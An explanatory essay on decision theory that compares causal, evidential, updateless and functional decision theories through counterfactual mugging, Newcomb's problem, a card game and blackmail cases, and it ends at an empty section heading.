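# Acting for the sake of counterfactual selves: causal and updateless decision theory

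## What do causal and updateless decision theory disagree about?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices very reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega explains the arrangement to the agent and asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

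Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, put the question to readers of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, and closed off most of the easy ways out. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying earns it no reputation. Nothing else in the world turns on the decision. The agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to bind itself beforehand, for instance by signing a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also had an answer for readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He asked them to assume that this coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches, so that there is no crowd of luckier copies collecting $10,000 elsewhere. (The idea had a forerunner. One commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran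 had blogged in 2007 about Joshua Von Korff, who had come up with much the same case.)

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay if asked | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Agent would refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

Paying looks like an excellent bet across its whole row, but in the tails column, where the agent now stands, it just gives away $100. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges by the column and refuses, while one that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) judges by the row and pays. According to LessWrong's page on the case, there is wide agreement that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. The dispute is over whether an agent that made no commitment should pay once Omega asks.

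### Expected utility, evidence and policies

CDT and UDT agree on a good deal, including that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She thinks she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and having fun −0.6, so she should study.

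The probabilities in such a sum change as the agent learns things. If an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, the chance of drawing a red ball first is one half. Once a red ball has been removed, the chance that the next one is red drops to four ninths. Updating on evidence means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before taking its observations into account. In Omega's game, the prior probabilities of heads and tails are each one half. When Omega reports tails, an agent that updates lowers the probability of heads to zero.

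A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Only one observation in Omega's game calls for an action, so the agent can choose between two policies: pay if asked, or refuse if asked. A policy is *ex ante* optimal if it has the highest expected utility under the prior. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe this as the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to at some time, possibly hypothetical, before it found itself in the problem. Paying is the *ex ante* optimal policy here, because it yields $4,950 on average and refusing yields nothing.

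### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle about predictors is older than Omega's coin. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed which the agent will choose. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both.

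| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, given everything it now knows. The contents of the opaque box were fixed before the agent chose, so its choice can't change them. Taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so a CDT agent takes both.

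Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is excellent news because it is strong evidence that the million is there. Schwarz calculates that, for an agent 95 percent confident in the prediction, taking one box has an expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as efficacy versus auspiciousness, because CDT ranks acts by what they bring about and EDT ranks them by what they are a sign of.

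Each camp finds its own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich, while those who take two rarely do. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than people in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever it contained, and it seems odd to reject advice you already know a better-informed friend would give. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years and are nowhere near a consensus.

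### What the coin adds

In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer usually leaves with a million dollars, whether or not one-boxing is rational. The agent that pays Omega after the coin comes up tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return. Only its counterfactual self, the version of the agent that would have existed had the coin come up heads, stood to gain.

This is why EDT, which sides with the one-boxers, gives no support to paying. Taking one box is good news because the agent doesn't yet know what the opaque box holds. Omega's agent does know how the coin fell. Its paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but it has already ruled heads out, so the only news left in the act is the loss of $100. The EDT agent refuses. So does the CDT agent, for the simpler reason that the loss is all that paying would cause. (Both verdicts assume that the agent does not suspect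 itself of being a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. An agent with that suspicion may reason differently.)

Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In all-upside cases, an agent that decides from the standpoint of its earlier self does better in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, where the gains go to "other possible selves" that the deciding agent no longer believes in. LessWrong's account classes Newcomb's problem as all-upside. The distinction matters for the argument over paying in counterfactual mugging because "one-boxers end up richer" has no straightforward counterpart there, since among agents who have seen tails, those who refuse to pay end up richer.

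The disagreement can arise without a being as strange as Omega. Scott Garrabrant felt that the mugging seemed like an attempt to trick the agent, and preferred a card game with the same structure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, *p*, that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob can't watch Alice after she draws, but he knows very well how she thinks.

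Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, *p* is zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob expects her to hide either card, *p* is one half and she loses 25 cents. Showing looks clearly better in this round. But if Alice is someone who shows a Low card, Bob will take a hidden card to be High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Over many rounds, showing Low costs her an average of 50 cents a round, while always hiding costs her 25. To keep the better habit, an Alice with a Low card has to give up 25 cents for the sake of an Alice with a High card, who does not exist in this round. People do something similar when they decline to answer an innocent question so that their silence will give nothing away on a day when the answer is less innocent.

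### Choosing without updating

UDT appeared on the same forum about five months after Nesov's post. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described the agent as a computer program that receives one input, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns one output. Possible worlds are also programs, and some of them run the agent as a part. The agent considers how all these worlds would unfold under each possible output, and returns the output that does best overall, with each world weighted by its prior probability.

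This procedure has no step where the agent discards the worlds that its observations contradict. The agent can safely ignore a world if that world never presents it with this input and does not depend on its output in any other way. The heads world does depend on its output, because Omega decides whether to pay there by predicting what the agent does on tails. So the heads world stays in the sum, with its full weight of one half. Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first example, though he swapped heads and tails. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev explained what the name implies for the mugging: the agent does learn that it is in the tails world, but this makes no difference to its choice.

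An updateless agent still uses evidence, though its name suggests otherwise. In Dai's second example, the urn of red and white balls, the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red before each draw, and it wants the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. Its best policy is to state the share of red balls still in the urn, so after one red ball it says four ninths, as an agent that updates would. Its actions can depend on whatever it sees, but it compares policies using a fixed set of probabilities.

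Dai's first version picked the best output for each input separately, which turned out to be a flaw. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20. Someone also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that considers its answer to heads separately may take the $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 on tails. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published a revision in February 2010 in which the agent chooses an entire policy at once. Such an agent takes the $20 whichever way the coin lands. UDT now usually means this version, in which the agent acts on the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, without first discarding the worlds its observations rule out.

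Both halves of that definition are needed, because an agent could learn that the coin fell tails, update, and only then compare the policies of paying and refusing. It would find refusing better by $100. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". Theories are called updateful if the agent conditions on its observations before comparing its options, as CDT and EDT usually require. According to Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that chooses policies by its prior can always pick one that mimics updating, but an agent that updates cannot always mimic one that chooses by its prior.

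A UDT agent pays Omega if paying was the better bet beforehand, which depends on the agent's prior. It would not pay everyone who tells a story like Omega's. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If the prior makes No-mega likely enough, refusing is the better policy. With Nesov's sums, this happens when the agent thinks it has more than about a one in three chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega.

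CDT and UDT therefore differ on whether to update before comparing options, and on what counts as depending on the agent's choice. In CDT only the effects of the choice count, whereas in UDT a prediction that matches the choice without being caused by it also counts. EDT can agree with UDT about the prediction and still recommend refusal, because it updates first. But an agent that put off updating and otherwise reasoned causally might also refuse. If Omega had scanned the agent's brain before the toss, nothing the agent decided after the scan could cause Omega to predict anything different.

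### Three open questions

Defenders of causal and updateless decision theory disagree mainly about whether the agent should pay. Both sides accept that paying was the better policy before the toss and that the coin fell tails, but they disagree about which of these facts should determine the choice.

Another question is what happens when the stakes grow. The sums so far treat utility as proportional to money, which is harmless at $100 and $10,000. Readers of Nesov's post raised the stakes, and in one reader's version Omega asks for fifteen murders on tails, while the prize on heads is the secret of safe artificial intelligence. A bounded utility function has a highest and a lowest possible value, so for an agent with one, a prize can't gain value without limit as it gets bigger. Does that make the agent less willing to do what Omega asks, and does it matter how well things are already going?

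The remaining question is whether several agents that all want the same thing for the world would choose the same policy if each chose the one that looks best by its own prior.

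## How does each theory work out whether to pay?

A CDT agent and a UDT agent can start with the same beliefs and utilities and hear the same announcement from Omega, yet the CDT agent values paying at minus $100 and the UDT agent values it at plus $4,950. The values differ because the agents use the news about the coin at different points and hold different things fixed when they imagine acting differently.

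### The causal calculation

An agent that follows CDT starts from what it has seen. It conditions on its observation and lists the acts open to it. For each act, it works out what would happen if it performed that act while everything the act can't cause stayed as it was. Then it takes the act with the highest expected utility. In symbols, it looks for the act *a* that maximises

𝔼[ U | do(act = *a*), observation = *x* ]

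Here 𝔼 stands for expected value, U for utility and *x* for what the agent has observed, and the vertical bar means "given". The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws causal relations as arrows between variables. The operation do(act = *a*) sets the act to *a*, cuts any arrows leading into it, and recalculates only the variables downstream.

In Omega's game, *x* is "tails". Conditioning on it gives heads a probability of zero, so the agent ignores the $10,000 when it compares its options. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

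EDT uses the same formula without the *do*: 𝔼[ U | act = *a*, observation = *x* ]. The agent treats its own act as one more piece of evidence. In Newcomb's problem this change makes the agent take one box instead of two, but once the coin has landed tails, it makes no difference to whether the agent pays.

### The updateless calculation

The most compact statement of UDT comes from McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a three-page note that strips out nearly all the motivation and leaves the machinery. The version that matters here is the revised one, in which the agent picks a whole policy at once and so avoids the coordination failure of Dai's first attempt. It scores each policy *f* by

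EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E), summed over every E

| Symbol | Meaning | In Omega's game |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂, … | Programs, one for each possible world | A heads world and a tails world |
| *f* | A mapping from every possible input to an output, which is to say a policy | "Pay on hearing tails" or "refuse on hearing tails" |
| E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ | A list of histories, one for each program, recording how it runs | What happens on heads, and what happens on tails |
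| M(*f*, E) | The probability that these would be the histories if the agent implemented *f* | 1 for the list that fits *f*, if Omega never errs |
| U(E) | The utility of the whole list | Half the agent's takings on heads plus half its takings on tails |

The agent computes EU for every policy, keeps the best one, *f*\*, and returns *f*\*(X) when it receives an input X. As McAllister points out, the first stage doesn't involve the input. An agent with a good memory could therefore do this calculation once and reuse *f*\* for every input.

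If *f* is the policy of paying, M puts all its probability on the list in which Omega hands over $10,000 on heads and the agent hands over $100 on tails. That list is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Under the policy of refusing, no money moves in either world, and the score is $0. So *f*\* is the policy of paying. The agent uses the news that the coin fell tails only after choosing *f*\*, to look up what it prescribes for that input.

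The coin's one-half chances are part of U, which scores all the worlds together. M covers uncertainty about how each program would run if the agent followed a given policy, so it isn't a prior over worlds. Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, explains that if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U splits into a probability for each world and a utility within it. Omega's game meets this condition, which is why the sum looks like an ordinary expected value.

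### When paying is the better policy

The same sum gives a rule for any version of the deal. Let *p* be the prior probability of heads, *b* the prize and *c* the cost. Refusing scores zero, so paying is the better policy when

*p* · *b* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With a fair coin, this means paying whenever the prize is larger than the cost. With Nesov's sums, *p* only has to exceed 1 in 101. A coin that came up heads once in a hundred tosses would still leave the paying agent a dollar ahead per toss on average. (All of this treats utility as proportional to money.)

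Omega doesn't have to be infallible either. Dai assumed only that choosing to pay makes a favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and it is easy to say how large. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability *q*₁ if the agent's policy is to pay, and *q*₀ if its policy is to refuse. The condition becomes

*p* · *b* · (*q*₁ − *q*₀) > (1 − *p*) · *c*

If Omega is right with the same probability *r* about agents who would pay and agents who wouldn't, then *q*₁ − *q*₀ equals 2*r* − 1. With a fair coin and the usual sums, a policy of paying has the higher expected value if *r* is above 50.5 percent, which is barely better than chance.

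An agent will refuse to pay if the left-hand side is zero, which can happen in two ways. The agent can learn that the coin fell tails and set *p* to zero, or it can decide that its choice makes no difference to the prediction, so that *q*₁ − *q*₀ is zero. LessWrong's page on UDT describes a case where only the second can apply. Suppose that Omega has already scanned the agent to build its simulation, but has not yet revealed the coin, and someone offers the agent a binding commitment to pay. An EDT agent accepts, because heads is still possible and its choice is evidence about the simulation. A CDT agent would have accepted before the scan, but now declines because nothing it does can affect the scan.

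### Updating and dependence are separate choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses this observation to classify decision theories. A mechanised graph is a causal graph in which every ordinary variable has a second variable attached, called its mechanism, that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which in a problem with one decision is the agent's policy. An accurate prediction depends on the decision rule, not on the act. This fits Omega's case because on heads the agent neither pays nor refuses, so Omega can predict only the rule for what the agent would have done.

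A decision theory then has to settle two questions. The first is whether the agent conditions on its observations and selects an act, or selects a decision rule without conditioning on them. The second is how the choice is linked to the outcome. If the link is evidential, the agent conditions on its choice. If it is causal, the agent intervenes on its choice in a model of physical causes. If it is functional, the agent intervenes in a model whose variables include the outputs of algorithms. Combining the answers gives six theories, and the paper works out what each does in three problems.

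In Newcomb's problem the agent can't see the prediction, but in Transparent Newcomb it can, because both boxes are see-through. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma the agent plays against a copy with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

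| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The middle column is the closest to counterfactual mugging, because in both problems the agent has already seen the fact it would like to have influenced. In that column, every updateful theory takes both boxes and every updateless theory takes one, whatever kind of dependence it uses. In the last column, the agent has no observation to set aside, so only the kind of dependence matters, and both causal theories defect.

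Updateless CDT shows that an agent can reason causally and still pay Omega. It picks the decision rule *r* that maximises 𝔼[ U | do(rule = *r*) ] in a physical causal model. It doesn't condition on any observation, so the expectation still includes the heads world. If Omega bases its prediction on the decision rule itself, the model has an arrow from the rule to the prediction, and paying has its full expected value of $4,950.

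Updateless CDT refuses to pay if the agent's rule has no causal effect on Omega's prediction, as when Omega works from an old copy of the agent's source code. Similarly, in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' rules. Changing one player's rule doesn't change the other's, so updateless CDT defects.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes two blackmail cases in which the profitable policy is to refuse to pay. In the first, a researcher who can predict a trading program builds a virus that will cost both the researcher and the program at least $150 million each unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, so the researcher blackmails a CDT program. An updateless variant of CDT adopts the policy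 of refusing, so the researcher doesn't release the virus. In the second case, "retro blackmail", the researcher makes the prediction from a copy of the program's original source code. The program's later choices can't affect that copy, so even the updateless variant pays.

Whether a causal reasoner would pay if it didn't update depends on where Omega gets its information, which Nesov's story doesn't specify.

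### Functional decision theory

The last row of the table is functional decision theory, or FDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts from the idea that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, and that other things in the world can depend on the same function. For example, two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence. If both calculators happened to be pink, replacing the one in Paris with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

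A good predictor resembles a second calculator running the agent's function. So where a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, and picks the *a* that maximises

𝔼[ U | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*) ]

P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of functions. The variable FDT(P, G, *x*) in that graph represents the output of the agent's own procedure given P, G and the observation *x*. The CDT formula conditions on the observation, which rules out worlds, but here the observation only picks out which output the agent is setting.

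Yudkowsky and Soares work through Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. A CDT agent who sees two full boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An FDT agent who sees the same boxes chooses what its decision function outputs when the box is full. If the output is "take one", there is a 99 percent chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. In the remaining 1 percent, the agent finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, so the average payoff is $990,010. If the output is "take both", the million is there only when the predictor is wrong, and the average payoff is $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes only the million and leaves the $1,000.

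Omega's game goes the same way. The output for "tails" settles both what the agent does on tails and what Omega predicts on heads, the coin keeps its prior chances, and the agent pays. (Here the agent chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over whole policies, but it would make no difference in these cases.)

Schwarz points out that, oddly, FDT treats the million the agent can see as irrelevant. Its recommendation depends instead on what the box would contain under different assumptions about what FDT recommends. All but one of those assumptions must be false as a matter of logic, because a function that returns "take one" on a given input could no more have returned "take both" than 6,288 + 1,048 could have had a different sum. Philosophers call such assumptions counterpossible, and there is no settled account of how to reason with them.

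Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph G as given, and describe working out the dependencies in it from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. This problem is easier for the causal theories. For updateless CDT one could, at least in principle, run a randomised trial that assigned decision rules to agents and recorded how they fared, but nobody can say what the equivalent experiment for a logical variable would be.

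UDT has the same gap, though its notation hides this. M covers everything about how outcomes depend on the policy, but Dai called it only a "mathematical intuition" and McAllister leaves it unspecified. The formula for EU(*f*) therefore makes the theory updateless without settling what sort of dependence it uses. Dai leans towards evidential dependence. LessWrong quotes Nate Soares as recalling that Dai does not endorse FDT's causal-style graphs and is hoping for something closer to ordinary conditioning. The choice may matter less in practice than it seems to, since according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed, and is probably an adequate substitute.

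One attempt to replace M with something exact uses a search for proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy would lead to that outcome, and returns the first policy for which it finds one. This gives the right answer in retro blackmail, because a program that refuses provably never gets blackmailed. But when a policy leads to good outcomes only on average, as paying Omega does, the search has no definite outcome to prove. A more serious problem is that a false premise implies anything. If the procedure is given an algorithm that always outputs "Low", it can prove that the best possible outcome would follow if the algorithm output "Medium", so it may recommend "Medium" even though "High" is better.

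### A card game without a predictor

Alice's card game has no predictor like Omega or Newcomb's, and no copy of the agent like the opponent in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Bob sees only whether Alice shows her card, then states *p*, his probability that it is High, and she loses *p*² dollars. *Embedded Agency* adds that Bob loses *p*² if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. High and Low are equally likely, and Alice has four policies to compare.

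| Alice's policy | What Bob takes a hidden card to be | Loss on Low | Loss on High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show both | Never sees one | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show Low, hide High | High | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide Low, show High | Low | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide both | Either, equally likely | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Three of the four policies reveal which card the agent holds, and they all cost the same. A UDT agent compares the policies' average costs and hides both cards. A CDT agent holding a Low card conditions on it, sees that showing it costs nothing, and shows it.

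*Embedded Agency* calls the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the paying condition shows why. If Alice hides both cards instead of showing Low, she loses 25 cents more when she draws Low and 75 cents less when she draws High. With even odds, 0.5 × 75 is more than 0.5 × 25, so hiding both cards is better by 25 cents on average, which matches the difference between the averages in the table.

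Let *h* be the chance of a High card. Hiding both cards costs *h*² dollars whatever Alice draws, while the other policies cost *h* dollars on average. Since *h*² is less than *h* whenever *h* is strictly between zero and one, hiding both cards is the best policy at any such odds. In Omega's deal, by contrast, a sufficiently biased coin makes refusing the better policy.

Here, Bob's understanding of Alice plays the role that Omega's prediction plays in the mugging. Bob's ability is much more ordinary than Omega's, and people who play poker with their friends have some of it.

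### Scoring policies and scoring theories

Researchers have started to build agents that choose among policies in this way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for situations where an agent has no sound basis for assigning probabilities to some of its hypotheses. The program keeps a set of admissible ways of evaluating a policy, scores each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the best score. Its update rule is relevant to Omega's coin because, when an observation rules out a branch of events, the program carries the value of that branch forward in a separate term instead of deleting it. This keeps judgements made before and after the observation consistent.

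The team tested the program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. Each policy was a probability of taking one box. The simulated predictor based its prediction on the policy itself, and the team varied its accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. Over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy in each case, taking one box when the accuracy was above 55 percent and two when it was below. The threshold follows from the same reasoning as Omega's, since 2*r* − 1 has to exceed the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one tenth here.

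The experiment is weak evidence about paying Omega, though. Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also saw nothing relevant before choosing, so the update rule made no difference. An ordinary EDT agent would also have taken one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent. A test with transparent boxes, or with a coin that has already landed, would be more informative.

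In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) mainly objects that philosophers keep declaring one theory better than another without saying what they mean by "better". Sjölander proposes measuring a theory by the average utility that would result if a policymaker made everyone follow it. For Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT then does better than EDT only if Δ is smaller than the same ratio as before, the small prize divided by the large one. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better once Δ exceeds one in a thousand. But if the predictor uses only things the theory doesn't affect, such as age and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better.

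This makes part of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem a factual question about the predictor. The same isn't true of counterfactual mugging, where the answer also depends on whom the average covers. If everyone followed a theory that recommends paying, and Omega's predictions responded to that, people would gain an average of $4,950 per encounter across heads and tails. If the average covers only people whose coin landed tails, they would lose $100 each.

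## Is a gain in a world that did not happen worth anything to the agent?

An agent that has seen tails can count the $10,000 it could have won on heads as a reason to pay, or it can give that money no weight. It isn't obvious whether this choice is about what the agent believes or what it values.

UDT and CDT agents seem to disagree about whether to pay Omega without disagreeing about how the coin fell. Suppose that, once Omega has announced tails, a bystander offers the agent a side bet on the coin. A UDT agent will bet on tails at any odds, because nobody makes the offer if the coin lands heads, so its policy for the offer has no effect there. It will still pay Omega the $100. If an agent's beliefs are whatever guides its bets, the UDT agent is as sure of tails as the CDT agent is, and the weight of one half that it still gives to heads when it compares policies must be something other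 than a degree of belief.

### Updating as ceasing to care

In the causal calculation, the agent removes the heads world and then rescales what is left. The rescaling divides every option's score by the same number, so it can't change their order. Without it, paying scores 0.5 × −$100 = −$50, refusing scores $0, and the agent still refuses. Only the removal affects the choice, and it is equivalent to multiplying the heads world by zero. The agent would act the same way whether it used zero because the heads world isn't real or because it doesn't care about that world.

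In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, its utility function drops everyone who hasn't made the same observation. After seeing the coin land tails, it no longer cares about its counterpart who saw heads, so it refuses to pay. Dai offers this as one possible account of human selfishness. People aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains, so they can't start life with a utility function that singles them out. They could end up with one by narrowing their concern as they learn who they are.

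A CDT agent can reject this description of what it does. In its view, it learned from seeing tails that nobody is in a heads world waiting for $10,000, so it hasn't become callous towards anyone.

The two readings differ when the agent's choice affects whether it exists to observe anything. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. An agent that assigns zero utility to every world without itself will press if the world containing it has a utility above zero. But the zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary, so adding ten to every outcome should change nothing, yet here it could change whether the agent presses. Someone who thinks of updating as a loss of concern therefore has to say how good it is not to exist, which ordinary updating never requires. Omega's coin avoids this difficulty because, if the coin lands tails, the agent hears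 "tails" whatever its policy is.

### Probability as a degree of caring

If updating can be a change in what an agent cares about, perhaps the prior already measured how much the agent cared about each possible world. Dai considers this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which compares four accounts of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds.

| What exists | What the weights measure | Dai's worry |
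|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which one is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
| All possible worlds | Belief about which one the agent is in | Nothing favours one world beforehand, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary |
| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about each one | The degrees of caring seem arbitrary |

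Dai leans towards the last account because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information, and it is hard to say where that information came from. Values don't need a source of this kind, because people are allowed to care more about one thing than another.

One reader objected that this makes rationality a matter of taste, because if the weights are up to the agent, it could care only about the worlds where everything works out nicely. Dai replied that people don't have such preferences and can't adopt them at will, any more than they can make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would start putting all his money into lottery tickets. The reader said this was a good point and that he would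 have to think about it.

Dai's reply deals with people who would like to choose convenient weights. It has less force against someone who sincerely cares most about the worlds where his ticket wins, since on this account he isn't making a mistake. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives a good example of what this account seems to miss. If a man believes there is a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, it feels wrong to dismiss this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate.

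Matolcsi nevertheless thinks that probabilities depend on values in strange cases, and uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. At each waking she can choose to get a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get one if a random number generator produces a number below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* at which she has no preference between the two options. If she thinks that eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, her probability is one third. If she thinks the repetition adds nothing, it is about 0.38.

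Another problem with using the caring account to defend paying Omega is that Dai's version assumes every possible world is real. On that assumption, the heads world exists, so the agent cares about something real. Someone who thinks that only the tails world is real would still need a reason to care about a world they believe doesn't exist.

### Preferences over lists of worlds

UDT doesn't require the agent to have probabilities for worlds at all, since the U in McAllister's formula scores a whole list of histories at once. Only under the condition given in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, that preferences about each world are independent of the others, does U break up into a sum:

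U(E₁, E₂, …) = *p*₁ · *u*₁(E₁) + *p*₂ · *u*₂(E₂) + …

Each *p* is a weight for a world, and each *u* is a utility function for events within it.

Some preferences can't be split into a separate term for each world. Suppose an agent wants a certain poem to survive on at least one side of the coin. The list has a utility of 1 if the poem survives on heads, on tails or on both, and 0 if it is lost on both. Saving it on heads alone raises utility by 1, and so does saving it on tails alone. In a sum of separate terms, saving it on both would raise utility by 2, but the actual increase is only 1. No choice of weights and utilities can make the sum match, because the value of saving the poem in one world depends on whether it survives in the other.

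When the sum does work, the agent's choices reveal only the products *p* · *u*. Suppose one agent facing Omega's deal gives the two worlds equal weight and values a dollar the same in both. A second agent gives heads a weight of one quarter and tails three quarters, but values a dollar on heads three times as much as a dollar on tails. For the second agent, paying scores 0.25 × 3 × 10,000 − 0.75 × 100 = 7,425, which is one and a half times the first agent's 4,950. Refusing scores zero for both. The second agent's score for every policy in every other problem involving these two worlds is also one and a half times the first's, so the two always choose alike. Their behavior as updateless agents therefore cannot show which of them thinks heads is as likely as tails and which thinks heads is less likely but cares more about what happens there.

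This exchange doesn't work for a world whose weight is zero, because however much the agent cares about that world, zero times $10,000 is still zero and can't justify paying $100. An agent that pays after seeing tails must therefore be using weights that are separate from its current beliefs, as the side bet suggested.

Whether a UDT agent should have separable preferences in the first place is a harder question. The usual argument for separability is that only one world is actual, so events in the others shouldn't affect what the agent wants in this one. Garrabrant points out that an agent willing to pay Omega has already rejected this way of thinking, and he concludes that expected utility theory itself is a mistake. That seems too quick as a lesson from Omega's game, where the two worlds are linked by a prediction and not by the agent's preferences. An agent can pay and still value each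 world separately, as the sum of $4,950 does. But Garrabrant is right that an updateless agent needs some other argument for separability. (This will matter for agents with bounded utility, since a bound might apply to each world or to the whole list.)

### Caring about worlds one is absent from

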